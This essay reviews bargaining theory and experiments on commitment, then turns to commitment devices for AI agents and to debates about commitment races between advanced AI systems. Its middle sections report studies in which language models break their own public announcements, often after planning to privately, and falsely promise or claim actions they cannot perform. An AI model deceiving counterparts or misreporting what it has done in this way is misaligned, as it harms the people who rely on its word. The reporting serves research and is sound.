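The parties can also lose the surplus when they do not know whether a commitment will hold. In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, each party learns its own cost of backing down only after making its demand, and it does not learn the other's. Each may demand a lot in the hope that its own cost turns out high and the other's low. If both costs turn out high, there is no deal. Tatur, in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, points out that this model explains waste better than it explains the split. Crawford assumes how the parties divide the surplus if neither is committed, and the outcome approaches that division as commitments weaken.

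Miettinen and Perea contrast their result with a 2008 model by Tore Ellingsen and Miettinen, in which commitments cannot be reversed and attempts to commit may fail. Both parties then try to commit to the entire surplus. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, they end in deadlock 64% of the time.

Tatur studies commitments that nearly always fail. His example is Alexis Tsipras, the Greek prime minister, who declared in May 2015 that his government would not back down on pensions and labour issues. In July he accepted terms that broke almost all of his "red lines". Tatur argues that such announcements are still worth making because they set the starting point for the eventual compromise.

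In his model, both sides announce a demand. Each announcement has a small chance of being binding, and the other side knows that chance. A side that is not bound can insist on its demand or compromise. Suppose the chance is 5%, the sides are dividing 10 dollars, and each demands a little more than 5. If both compromise, they get 5 each. A side that insists gains the extra amount 95% of the time, but 5% of the time it faces a bound opponent and loses the whole deal. Insisting is therefore better only if the extra amount is more than 25 cents, so when demands are moderate, sides that are not bound compromise. Deadlock then requires both announcements to be binding, which has a 1 in 400 chance of happening.

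As the probability of being bound falls towards zero, the split approaches the Nash solution, weighted by the two sides' relative chances of being bound. If both sides value money equally and haggle equally well, a side that is three times as likely to be bound gets three quarters of the surplus. Even very weak commitments can therefore shift the split a long way while wasting almost none of the surplus.

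Commitments that outlast a single round waste more of the surplus. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), a commitment lasts until it lapses at random. The parties begin with incompatible demands and wait until one party's commitment lapses, so they lose some of the surplus to delay. The split is more equal when commitments lapse more quickly. *Alternating-offer bargaining with endogenous commitment* (2020) finds that delay is also possible in Rubinstein's game if the parties cannot reduce their proposals during bargaining.

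In larger groups, the effect of commitment depends on the voting rule. According to *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, inefficient equilibria always exist if everyone has to agree, but every equilibrium is efficient under majority rule. A proposer that needs only a majority can leave out anyone who demands too much.

### When an agreement sets a precedent

In all of these models, the parties divide a single surplus. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, considers two parties who divide a new surplus every period, as business partners do. In each period, a party can stay flexible or pay a small cost to commit to a share of at least half. If only one party commits, it gets the share it committed to. If both commit to shares that add up to more than the surplus, they lose that period's surplus. If both stay flexible, they divide it according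 to the status quo.

Suppose first that the parties' actions don't affect the status quo. A party that commits will then demand everything. It gains nothing by committing to a share it could expect under the status quo anyway. If both parties commit to more than that, their demands conflict, however modest they are. A flexible opponent gives in to any demand, so a party has no reason to ask for less than the whole.

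This is wasteful if the parties value the first part of the surplus more than the last. For example, if each party's payoff is the square root of its share, an equal split gives them a total payoff of 1.41. In these equilibria their total payoff averages at most 1, because they either clash or divide the surplus very unequally.

If each agreement becomes the status quo for the next period, a party that gives way once may be worse off in every later period, so it has more reason to resist. Pei proves that if the parties are patient and committing reduces their payoffs only slightly, there are equilibria in which both commit to half in almost every period and lose almost nothing. The parties still have to randomise a little. If both were certain to commit to half, one could avoid the loss from committing by staying flexible, and the other would then want to demand everything.

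These equilibria do not rely on punishments that both parties would rather renegotiate. But Pei shows only that they exist. The same game also has wasteful equilibria, and the proof does not establish which kind real parties would reach.

### What people do when they can commit

Chlaß and Miettinen tested responder commitment on 288 students in Jena, Germany, with 96 in each of three versions of the ultimatum game. A proposer and a responder divided 12 euros in whole euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing, so the surplus from agreeing was 10 euros. Participants kept the same role for 16 rounds and never met the same opponent twice.

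- In the ultimatum version, the responder fixed a minimum that the proposer could not see.
- In the second version, the proposer saw the responder's minimum before making an offer. The responder could raise the minimum later but could not go below it.
- In the third version, both sides fixed binding minimums simultaneously and saw each other's before the proposer made an offer.

The responder's minimum was binding in all three versions. The first two differed mainly in whether the proposer saw that minimum in time, so comparing them tests the effect of making a commitment visible.

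The table gives the predictions for self-interested players and the researchers' estimates for the end of the experiment, in euros. The prediction for the third version assumes that proposers see no point in committing.

| | Ultimatum | Responder commits | Both commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted payoffs (proposer, responder) | 12, 0 | 2, 10 | 2, 10 |
| Responder's minimum | 4.0 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Proposer's payoff | 5.9 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
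| Responder's payoff | 3.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |

The payoffs in the last column add up to slightly more than 12 because they come from fitted trends. The estimates of the minimums are also too high, because the method treats a minimum of 6 as anything from 6 to 6.99. Over all rounds, the estimated average minimum for the two commitment versions was 6.4, so the average that responders entered was probably close to 6.

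No responder committed to a minimum of 10 euros, although seven proposers tried a total of 39 times to keep 10 euros or more. In the late rounds of the second version, about 80% of responders' minimums were 5 or 6, and most of the rest were higher. By the end of the third version, nearly all minimums on both sides were 5 or 6, even though proposers had nothing to gain by committing.

Commitment also reduced failed agreements, each of which wasted 10 euros. The theory does not predict this difference, because in theory every version is efficient. Agreement rates approached 100% in the late rounds of both commitment versions. In the ultimatum version, they were 21 to 26 percentage points lower and did not improve with practice.

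Responders therefore earned about 2.3 euros more with commitment, while proposers earned about the same. Most of the responders' gain came from deals that would otherwise have failed. A simple explanation for much of this is that proposers who could see the minimum no longer had to guess it.

### Did responders hold back?

Chlaß and Miettinen conclude that committed responders used their advantage less aggressively than proposers did in the ultimatum version. This is true of the amounts each side claimed. Proposers offered 40% of the money on average, leaving 7.20 euros for themselves, while committed responders asked for about 6 euros.

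But a proposer gets 2 euros even without a deal. A proposer who keeps 7.20 is therefore claiming 5.20 of the 10-euro surplus, while a responder who asks for 6 is claiming 6. On this measure, responders were at least as aggressive as proposers. According to the paper's conclusion, responders earned more than proposers when only responders could commit, but its results show no significant difference over the 16 rounds. After the same adjustment, equal earnings would still mean that responders got 2 euros more of the surplus than proposers. So the advantage did shift to responders when only they could commit, although neither side used its advantage to claim nearly as much as self-interest predicts.

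The researchers consider four explanations. One is that people dislike unequal outcomes. This would pull both roles towards an even split, but they argue that it cannot explain why responders' commitments clustered more tightly around half than proposers' offers did. Another is random error, meaning that people choose better options more often but not always. This fits the second version. In the third, it predicts that responders will commit to more than proposers, but by the last round the two sides' commitments were indistinguishable.

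The researchers favour an explanation based on reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity. In their reciprocity model, a person who can no longer get at least 6 euros becomes spiteful, and counts each euro the other side gets as a loss of some fraction of a euro. If the fraction is two thirds, a responder refuses offers below 4 euros, and a proposer refuses to meet minimums above 6. The same fraction therefore accounts for both the offers and the commitments. In both cases, the side that leads gets 6 of the 10-euro surplus, so the model predicts a full reversal once the proposer's 2 euros are set aside. The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers did not measure the fraction separately. Also, if everyone had the same fraction, no ultimatum offers would be refused, but about a quarter were.

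The equal-opportunity explanation is based on how many different payoffs each person can bring about. A proposer in the ultimatum game can choose from about a dozen, while a responder has at most two for any offer. On this account, responders want compensation for having so little choice, and they want less compensation when they can limit the proposer's choices.

To test this, the researchers gave participants a questionnaire on moral reasoning. Responders who put more weight on equal rights set higher minimums in the ultimatum version, but this link disappeared when they could commit. When only responders could commit, proposers who put more weight on equal rights claimed less for themselves, but the effect faded as the responder's minimum rose and was gone at about 6 euros. Both findings fit the explanation. But in the ultimatum version, proposers who put more weight on equal rights initially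 claimed more, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts, and this effect took about 15 rounds to fade. The researchers also tested many links between values and behaviour, so some could have appeared by chance.

### Other experiments

Participants in Jena could not back down from a commitment. Chen, Wang and Zong (2023), in *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, let responders choose a minimum offer and the penalty they would pay for accepting less. Fewer than 40% chose a penalty large enough to make the minimum fully credible, even though proposers tended to offer more to those who did. People may therefore pass up a useful commitment even when they only have to choose it.

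In *To Commit or not to Commit?*, Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann (2014) tested a model in which one side's commitment makes agreement on a shared project less likely, because each side's cost of contributing is private information. The effect of commitment on agreement was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for participants who were not simply maximising their own payoffs.

Chlaß and Miettinen also describe a 2001 experiment by Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy, in which people played the ultimatum game through delegates. The other side could see what each delegate stood to earn. Using a delegate helped the side that sent one, whether it was the proposer or the responder.

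## What can bind an AI agent to its word?

The responders in Jena could commit because the experiment enforced their minimums. An AI agent in an ordinary negotiation needs another source of enforcement, because even an agent that would accept 1 dollar can write "I will reject anything below 9 dollars." Several devices can turn that statement into a commitment, and they differ in who can undo them and how much the other side can check.

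### Freezing the agent

The simplest device, listed by Schelling, is an agent whose instructions its owner cannot change. For a language model, that means freezing the prompt and the weights (the numbers learned in training). If the owner can still edit the prompt, start again with a new copy or take over the conversation, the other side can ignore the agent and wait for the owner. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives an extreme case of an owner giving up control: nuclear control systems, presumably built by the Soviet Union, that sensors alone could trigger.

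The other side also has to know what kind of agent it is facing. Reading the agent's weights is little help because, as Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, the weights are millions of numbers with no meaning to another agent. Testing a copy of the agent is more useful, but only if the copy matches the agent that will negotiate.

Trusted hardware can show a counterpart which code an AI agent is running. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes protected areas of a processor that hide data from the machine's operator, prevent tampering and produce a cryptographic proof of the running code. This proof, called "remote attestation", lets a counterpart check a model's digital fingerprint before negotiating with it. The protection slows recent NVIDIA chips by no more than 7%, but researchers have extracted secrets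 from such hardware by measuring cache timing and memory access patterns.

Attestation shows which model and prompt are running, but not how they will behave. A model told to "reject anything below 9" might still accept less in response to a clever argument. The owner can prevent this by putting the minimum in a few lines of ordinary code that block the acceptance of any lower offer, whatever the model writes. The counterpart then only has to verify those lines and check that the agent has no other way to accept.

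### Making it expensive to back down

An agent can commit while remaining free to back down if it puts money at stake, as Schelling's house buyer did with his bet. The responder in the 10-dollar game will hold to a minimum of 9 against an offer of 8 only if it would forfeit more than 8 dollars by accepting, so the deposit has to be almost as large as the surplus. A smart contract can hold the deposit in place of a third party, who would have an interest in settling privately. The contract must not let the owner withdraw the deposit early.

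Legal contracts are a weaker way to bind an agent. Schlegel and Sun note that contracts leave some cases unspecified and are expensive to enforce, which rules them out for small sums.

Reputation costs nothing to set up but works only if the agent expects future business. Suppose a responder with a reputation for toughness gets 9 dollars in each later deal, and one without it gets 1. If each later deal comes one round after the last and the discount factor is 0.9, protecting the reputation is worth 7.20 dollars with one more deal and 13.68 with two, so turning down 8 dollars today is worthwhile only in the second case. Other parties also have to observe the refusal and recognise the agent next time, and recognising it is difficult if its owner can open a new account.

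A third party could also vouch for an agent. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* considers a much more capable system that judges whether weaker ones intend to keep their agreements. Running such a system might cost more than the agreements are worth. The paper also considers networks in which two agents that cannot assess each other rely on a third that both trust, but the necessary trust may not exist.

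### Programs that read each other

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, which makes readable source code the commitment device. It works as follows.

1. Each owner submits a program and cannot change it afterwards.
2. Each program receives the other's source code as input.
3. Both programs run, and their outputs determine what each side does.

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

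The used bicycle is worth 40 dollars to the seller and 50 to the buyer. Suppose the two sides have discussed a price of 45, but nobody will enforce payment or delivery. Each cell gives the seller's gain, then the buyer's.

| | Buyer pays | Buyer does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Seller ships | 5, 5 | −40, 50 |
| Seller keeps the bicycle | 45, −45 | 0, 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Without commitment, the seller keeps the bicycle, the buyer keeps the money, and they lose the surplus of 10 that the trade would have created.

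Now suppose both owners submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, carry out the sale at 45 dollars. Otherwise, hand over nothing." The programs match, so the sale goes ahead and both sides gain 5. A buyer who submits anything else gets no bicycle and gains at most 0. The seller is in the same position, so neither has a reason to switch.

The same argument works for any whole-dollar price from 41 to 49. Program equilibrium therefore lets the two sides rely on a deal but does not determine which one. If the seller's program is fixed and public before the buyer writes one, the seller is a Stackelberg leader and can set the price at 49. The buyer's best response is to submit a copy of that program and gain 1 dollar. If both submit at once, with 49 in one program and 41 in the other, the programs do not match and there is no sale.

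### Repairing exact matching

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the matching program to a 1984 paper by McAfee. The program compares text instead of behaviour, so an extra blank line or a renamed variable prevents the sale even if both programs would have done the same thing. Two owners who have never met are unlikely to write identical code.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses proof instead of matching. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on a proof about the other, because of a result in logic known as Löb's theorem.

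- If a proof of S exists, each FairBot will find it and carry out the sale, which makes S true.
- The logical system the programs use can prove this fact about them: if S is provable, then S is true.
- Löb's theorem states that whenever the system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.
- So a proof of S does exist. Both programs find it, and the sale goes ahead.

Real programs cannot search for proofs forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that two FairBots with a limit on their search still cooperate if the limit is high enough. If the limit is too low to complete any proof, both defect. *Math for AI safety* (2026) emphasises that the programs need not be copies to cooperate this way, and that a cheat cannot exploit them. However, this approach requires code that a program can prove things about, which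 excludes today's neural networks for most purposes.

Simulation requires less of the other program. An "ε-grounded" FairBot cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one of them cooperates unconditionally, which takes about 20 runs on average if ε is 5%. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that the method is easy to implement and works even against programs that are hard to interpret.

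Cheats can exploit the unconditional cooperation. A buyer that never pays gets the bicycle with probability ε, which is worth 50ε on average. At a price of 45, an honest buyer gains 5, so cheating is less profitable than honesty as long as ε is below 10%. At a price of 49, an honest buyer gains only 1, so ε has to be below 2%. A seller who wants most of the surplus therefore needs a smaller ε, which requires longer simulations.

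With three parties, each simulation may have to run two others, so the number of simulations can grow without limit. Owners do not all have to choose the same method. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that a proof-based FairBot and a simulation-based one cooperate with each other. These fixes do not settle disagreements about the price.

Language models may make readable code more practical, because they can both write programs and interpret them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the programs' class names hidden and 84% with every name scrambled. Models did worse on programs that used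 randomness. A leader that commits through code therefore still runs some risk, because a follower that misreads the program may not respond as the leader expects.

### Sharing a secret on conditions

Commitment alone may not produce a deal if one side has private information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries dividing a territory. Country 1 makes an offer, and if country 2 refuses, they go to war. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong.

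Suppose the territory is worth 100 and war costs each side 10. Country 2 wins 80% of the time if it is strong and 20% if it is weak, so it expects 70 or 10 from fighting. If country 1 thinks there is a one in four chance that country 2 is strong, its best offer is 10. That gives it 70 on average, whereas an offer of 70, which both types would accept, leaves it with 30. If country 2 is strong, it rejects the offer of 10 and fights, and the war destroys 20 that the two could have shared.

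Country 2 could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack, so country 2 keeps its secret and the war goes ahead. Di Giovanni and Clifton's solution is a device that reveals the information only if the other side's device is bound to use it as agreed. Country 2 would open its bases only if country 1 had committed to a peaceful split and not to attack the weak point. A split of 80 to 20 gives each side 10 more than war.

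They prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives every party at least as much as it could expect if the others punished it. As with program equilibrium, this leaves many possible splits. Their first version recognises only specific devices, so it has the same weakness as exact matching. A second version avoids this by using simulation, and also terminates with more than two parties.

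Trusted hardware could serve a similar purpose by making an agent forget. In Schlegel and Sun's proposal, a buyer's agent inspects confidential information inside the hardware's protected area and forgets it if there is no sale. An agent that provably forgets past offers also cannot use them to build a reputation for holding out, which may shorten some negotiations.

### Do language models keep to what they announce?

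Most current agents have none of these devices and simply announce what they will do. Game theorists call an announcement "cheap talk" if the agent loses nothing by making it and faces no penalty for breaking it.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six one-round games. In one game, fishers choose how much to catch from a shared lake. The researchers told each model what it had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced, then asked for its actual choice. On average, models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, and changed little between groups of three and groups of five.

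The models had not chosen these announcements, and their instructions were to maximise their own payoff. The study has no version without announcements, so it cannot directly measure how much they influenced the models. But the scenarios cover every possible announcement, so a model that ignored its own would depart from it half the time in the three games with two options and five sixths of the time in the three games with six, or 66.7% on average. This is exactly GPT-5-mini's rate at every group size. The overall average is only about 10 percentage points lower, so most of the models seem to have given their announcements little weight.

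Models broke their promises in 72.9% of cases where they could gain by doing so without hurting the group, but in only 38.4% of cases where gaining meant hurting the group. For most models, the written reasoning usually contained no acknowledgment that they were breaking a promise.

In a second study, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models make their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action. The table shows the lowest and highest rates at which each model broke its announcements when all five agents ran on that model.

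| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 61.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

The agents had already planned most of these departures privately, including over 90% of them in the games where models broke their word most often. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say. Some broken announcements were also unselfish. In a game where diners split a restaurant bill equally, Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off than if all had ordered the expensive one.

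In mixed groups playing the same game, models also treated announcements differently. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced it, as if their announcements were binding. GPT and Claude took announcements as cheap talk and ordered the expensive dish anyway. A lone Llama agent averaged 0.82 per round among four GPT agents, who averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. Llama did worse when it spoke last, after hearing all the other announcements. These gaps were much smaller in the other games.

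When GPT and Claude played together, both ordered the expensive dish throughout instead of cooperating, and they earned the same. At first they nearly always announced the cheap dish, but repetition made their announcements accurate, and by the fourth round they were announcing their real choice.

### Promises that nothing can carry out

An agent may also promise something it cannot do. A selling agent might write "I will hold this price for you until tomorrow" when it keeps no memory between conversations. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen et al., 2026) measured this with 293 requests to assistants, such as requests for reminders and callbacks. When four small open-weight models had no tools and no information about their own limits, 45.9% of their replies either promised something impossible or claimed to have done something they had not. The rate for GPT-6.1 Sol was 4.4%, but that model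 also judged the replies.

Telling the small models about their limits reduced the rate of false promises to 25%. This made no difference when the models had a scheduling tool, because it did not get them to use the tool. Automatically checking replies and rewriting the faulty ones worked better, cutting the rate by 42.5 percentage points when the models had no tools. But rewriting a reply only removes the false promise, and for the promise to be kept, the agent has to call the tool that will carry it out.

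### How models respond to commitments

A leader also needs a follower that responds to its commitment. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) placed models in 1,535 high-stakes scenarios built around simple two-player games. It then added to the prompts a description of a device such as a binding contract or a mediator who privately recommends an action to each side. Across six models, the mediator increased the share of choices that were best for the two sides together by 31 percentage points, while contracts increased it by only 3.

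Contracts did harm in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each prefers to go straight while the other swerves. Contracts raised the share of games ending in a crash from 6% to 38%, and letting the players exchange messages raised it to 26%. Models often went straight when told that the other driver would swerve, which is the best response if the other driver is bound to do so. But the contract existed only as text in the prompt, so nothing stopped both models from going straight.

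*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) studied commitments that the environment enforces. In its Markov Commitment Games, each agent first proposes an action for itself. All agents then see the proposals and decide whether to commit to the joint plan. If everyone commits, the environment carries out the plan; otherwise, each agent is free to act as it likes.

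In a Prisoner's Dilemma, it matters that everyone commits. If the bicycle seller binds itself unconditionally to ship, the buyer's best response is not to pay. In a joint commitment, each side is bound only if the other is. Agents trained with joint commitments learned to propose and accept cooperation almost every time, while their probability of cooperating without one fell to zero. Agents trained independently, with no way to commit, ended up defecting.

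The agents also learned to take turns in a game where no single round could benefit both. One gained 2 while the other lost 1, and then they swapped, so each averaged 0.5 a round instead of 0. This worked only when they could commit to several rounds at once. Some versions of the training also penalised proposals that would leave any agent worse off, so not all the results come from self-interest alone.

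### Which agents can lead?

Joint commitments protect a deal without making either side the leader, because each side can veto the plan. To become a Stackelberg leader, an agent needs a restriction that binds it alone and that the other side can verify before responding. A minimum acceptable offer set in attested code works if the owner cannot override it. A large enough deposit in a smart contract also works, as does a published program that the owner can no longer change. Reputation can work too, but only for an agent with enough future business to protect.

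A frozen prompt that the counterpart cannot inspect gives an agent no more credibility than an announcement. Announcements can still move a trusting follower, as GPT's and Claude's did with Llama, but they work only because the follower mistakenly believes them, and the advantage will disappear once it stops. The experiments on announcements and prompted contracts therefore show how models handle statements that nothing enforces, but not how much a language model would gain in a bargain from a limit that software enforces and the other side can check.

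## What happens when both sides try to commit first?

Two bargaining agents may both be able to bind themselves in software. If each would give way on learning that the other had committed, each gains by committing before it learns anything. Daniel Kokotajlo calls this a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem*, an essay about advanced AI systems that can rewrite their own code.

Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents that choose actions purely by their expected future consequences. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats themselves. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can dictate terms. Which agent counts as first depends on what each has learned when it commits, so an agent that commits on Tuesday, unaware that its rival committed on Monday, has not given in to its rival.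 An agent can also lose the lead by thinking, because working out that a rival has probably committed puts the same pressure on it as seeing the commitment. It therefore has a reason to bind itself early, when it has thought very little about the problem.

### A race over 10 dollars

Suppose agents A and B are dividing 10 dollars, and each can either commit to demanding 8 or stay flexible. A flexible agent accepts the 2 dollars left by a committed one, and two flexible agents split the money equally. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff, then B's.

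| | B commits | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| A commits | 0, 0 | 8, 2 |
| A stays flexible | 2, 8 | 5, 5 |

This is a version of Chicken. It has two equilibria in which one agent commits and the other stays flexible. Neither equilibrium wastes money, but each agent prefers the one in which it gets the 8, and they have no way within the game to settle which to play.

There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which both agents commit with the same probability q. Committing then earns 8(1 − q) on average, and staying flexible earns 2q + 5(1 − q). These averages are equal when q is 0.6. Each agent then averages 3.20 dollars, compared with 5 if neither could commit, and 36% of the time they deadlock, meaning both commit and get nothing. More extreme demands make deadlock more likely. It would happen 4% of the time if the agents could commit only to 6, and 64% of the time if they could commit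 only to 9.

An agent might avoid information if its opponent would know it had it. Using the same numbers, suppose A can check whether B has committed before making its own choice. If B doesn't know this and still commits 60% of the time, checking raises A's average from 3.20 to 4.40, because A takes 8 when B is flexible and 2 when B is not. But if B knows that A will check, B commits every time and A gets 2, which is 1.20 less than it would average without checking.

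### Committing before thinking

Shared expectations can prevent a clash, as they did in Jena, where nearly all the students who committed simultaneously ended up asking for about half. AI systems from different developers may not share such expectations. In Kokotajlo's example, two systems each commit early to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share. One defines fairness by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into a war.

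For the earlier pair of bargainers, one of whom values each extra dollar less than the last, the two definitions give splits that differ by only about 4% of the money. If each bargainer insists on the split that favours it, both get nothing.

Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents may commit before they are wise enough to see the danger, because each does better by committing sooner, although the group would do better if they all learned more first. Costly fights are rare among people, but he answers that software can adopt devastating commitments that people could never keep, and can prove them more easily. Some AI systems may also have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation.

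A party can also refuse to observe the other's commitment. In Chicken, a driver gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel if the other driver is blindfolded. If both are blindfolded, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel, but they can still crash because each must choose without knowing what the other will do.

### Rejecting unfair demands some of the time

The simplest defence is never to give in. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated the strengths and danger of this policy with a story about two people who share an island. One always carries out his threats, and he makes the other his slave by threatening to blow them both up. She can free herself by visibly becoming someone who ignores threats, since threatening her then gains him nothing. But the bomber forgets that she has changed and threatens her over a coconut. She refuses, and he blows them both up. Parfit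 concludes that it was rational for her to become someone who ignores threats, but not to ignore this particular threat.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who thinks that sensible agents would not get into commitment races, proposes a milder rule. Suppose an agent thinks that the other side's fair share is f, and the other side demands a larger amount, d. The agent accepts with a probability just under f/d. The other side then averages slightly less than f, so it would have done better to ask for f. The table shows the results when a fair split is 5 dollars each, using a probability of exactly f/d for simplicity.

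| Demand | Chance of acceptance | Demander's average | Responder's average | Average waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 6 | 83% | 5.00 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 71% | 5.00 | 2.14 | 2.86 |
| 8 | 62.5% | 5.00 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 56% | 5.00 | 0.56 | 4.44 |

The rule saves part of the surplus, since a responder that rejected every demand above $5 would get nothing from any of these demanders. But the responder still bears nearly all the waste. Facing a demand of $6, it averages $1.67 less than it would from a fair split and $0.67 less than if it always accepted.

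The deterrent is therefore weak unless most responders use the rule. If one in ten responders accepts any demand, a demand of 8 earns 5.30 on average. The other nine would have to lower their chance of accepting it from 62.5% to about 58% to remove the gain. Yudkowsky's version partly does this by lowering the probability a little further for larger demands, so that they earn less on average than small ones.

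In the 10-dollar race, an agent that knew its rival followed this rule would have no reason to commit to 8. But the rival must also commit to the rule, because once it faces a fixed demand of 8, refusing costs it 2 dollars. To refuse 37.5% of the time, it needs some binding device or an updateless way of deciding.

The rule extends to other threats, and can apply even to a demand written on a rock. Suppose that in Chicken each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves gives each an average of 2, which both might consider fair. If one driver commits to going straight, the other can follow the rule by swerving 97% of the time. The committed driver then averages 1.85, less than from the coin toss. The driver who follows the rule loses about 4 on average, compared with 1 from always swerving and 100 from never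 swerving. A small risk of refusal is enough here to make committing worse than the coin toss, because the committed driver loses so much in a crash.

### When the two sides disagree about fairness

The rule does not require both sides to agree on what is fair, but they lose money if they disagree, for example if A thinks it deserves 6 dollars and B thinks 5 each is fair.

- If A makes the offer, it demands 6. B accepts five times in six, so A averages 5 and B averages 3.33.
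- If B makes the offer, it proposes 5 each. A thinks B deserves only 4, so it accepts four times in five, and each averages 4.

If A thinks it deserves 8, it accepts B's equal split only two times in five, so each side gets 2 on average. This is still better than certain deadlock, and neither side can gain by exaggerating what it considers fair.

Yudkowsky also has an older proposal for such disagreements, in which each side starts from the outcome it considers fair and adds a series of fallback outcomes. Each fallback is worse for both sides, but the side proposing it loses more. If one side's fair outcome gives both 100, its next might give itself 98 and the other side 99. The two series should eventually meet at a deal that wastes some value but is better than a fight.

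Anthony DiGiovanni, who researches conflict between AI systems, thinks some agents would refuse to join the procedure. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), he imagines a hostile AI that expects a friendly one to back down in a fight. If the hostile AI joins, the friendly one no longer has to fear a damaging fight and may demand more, so the hostile AI stays out. The friendly AI could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure, which is hard.

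### Does the other side respond to the rule?

DiGiovanni's main objection also applies to accepting unfair demands with a set probability. The rule prevents conflict only if nearly every agent adopts it, or if the other side observes it and chooses a best response. An agent adopts the rule because it fears being exploited if its policy depends on the other side's demands. DiGiovanni points out that the other side may reason the same way and commit to a high demand without first observing the agent's policy.

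The other side could also use this method. An agent that thinks it deserves 7 could reject more deals the further its counterpart's policy is from its own idea of fairness. A counterpart that wanted the best result would then adopt the view that 7 is fair. Each policy gives the other side a reason to adapt, but both policies fail if neither side does.

Yudkowsky answers that capable agents would not play a game in which whoever reasons one step further gets 9 dollars. They would choose policies that give opponents no reason to try this, and if an opponent tried anyway, they would refuse any offer below 9. The reply is that refusing itself depends on a view of how agents ought to bargain, which other agents may not share, and that it costs the refusing agent money too.

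The dispute is partly about whether advanced systems will reason alike. If two agents knew they used the same procedure, each could expect the other to reach the same answer. DiGiovanni doubts this will happen in bargaining. Agents with the same decision theory can still model a situation differently or start from different beliefs. The best way to bargain also depends on whom an agent expects to meet, so systems with different histories may learn different habits. They may also have to bargain over high stakes before they become very capable. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because a wider range of agents will accept fair demands than aggressive ones, but he objects to treating this as certain.

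### Does updateless choice end the race?

An updateless agent can think for as long as it likes and then do what a wiser version of its earlier self would have committed to. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent some careless commitments, such as ignoring a rival's idea of fairness only because the agent had never thought of it. But the main incentive to commit first remains, because each agent still does not want its demand to depend on the other's.

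Two updateless agents are therefore back in the 10-dollar race, each choosing based on what it believed before learning about the other. An agent expects to do better by committing if it puts the chance of its rival committing below 60%. If both put it at 50%, each expects 4 dollars from committing and 3.50 from staying flexible, so both commit and get nothing. Neither has miscalculated, but they would have avoided the deadlock if either had put the chance above 60%.

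Yudkowsky objects to the impression this argument can give that updateless agents are afraid of information. He argues that an updateless agent can learn anything safely because it responds to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted. His critics agree, but they say the earlier self still has to decide whether the agent's demand should change with what it learns about its rival. Changing the demand avoids deadlock but makes the agent easier to exploit, and the better choice depends on prior beliefs, which may differ between agents.

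More intelligence may not help agents avoid conflicting commitments. A stronger Go program can beat a person more easily, but not a copy of itself. Greater ability gives bargainers better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to gain at each other's expense. It is also unclear whether agents that commit aggressively would outlast those that always adapt. Aggressive agents gamble heavily on their prior beliefs, while adaptive ones avoid fights but may lose much of what they have to bullies.

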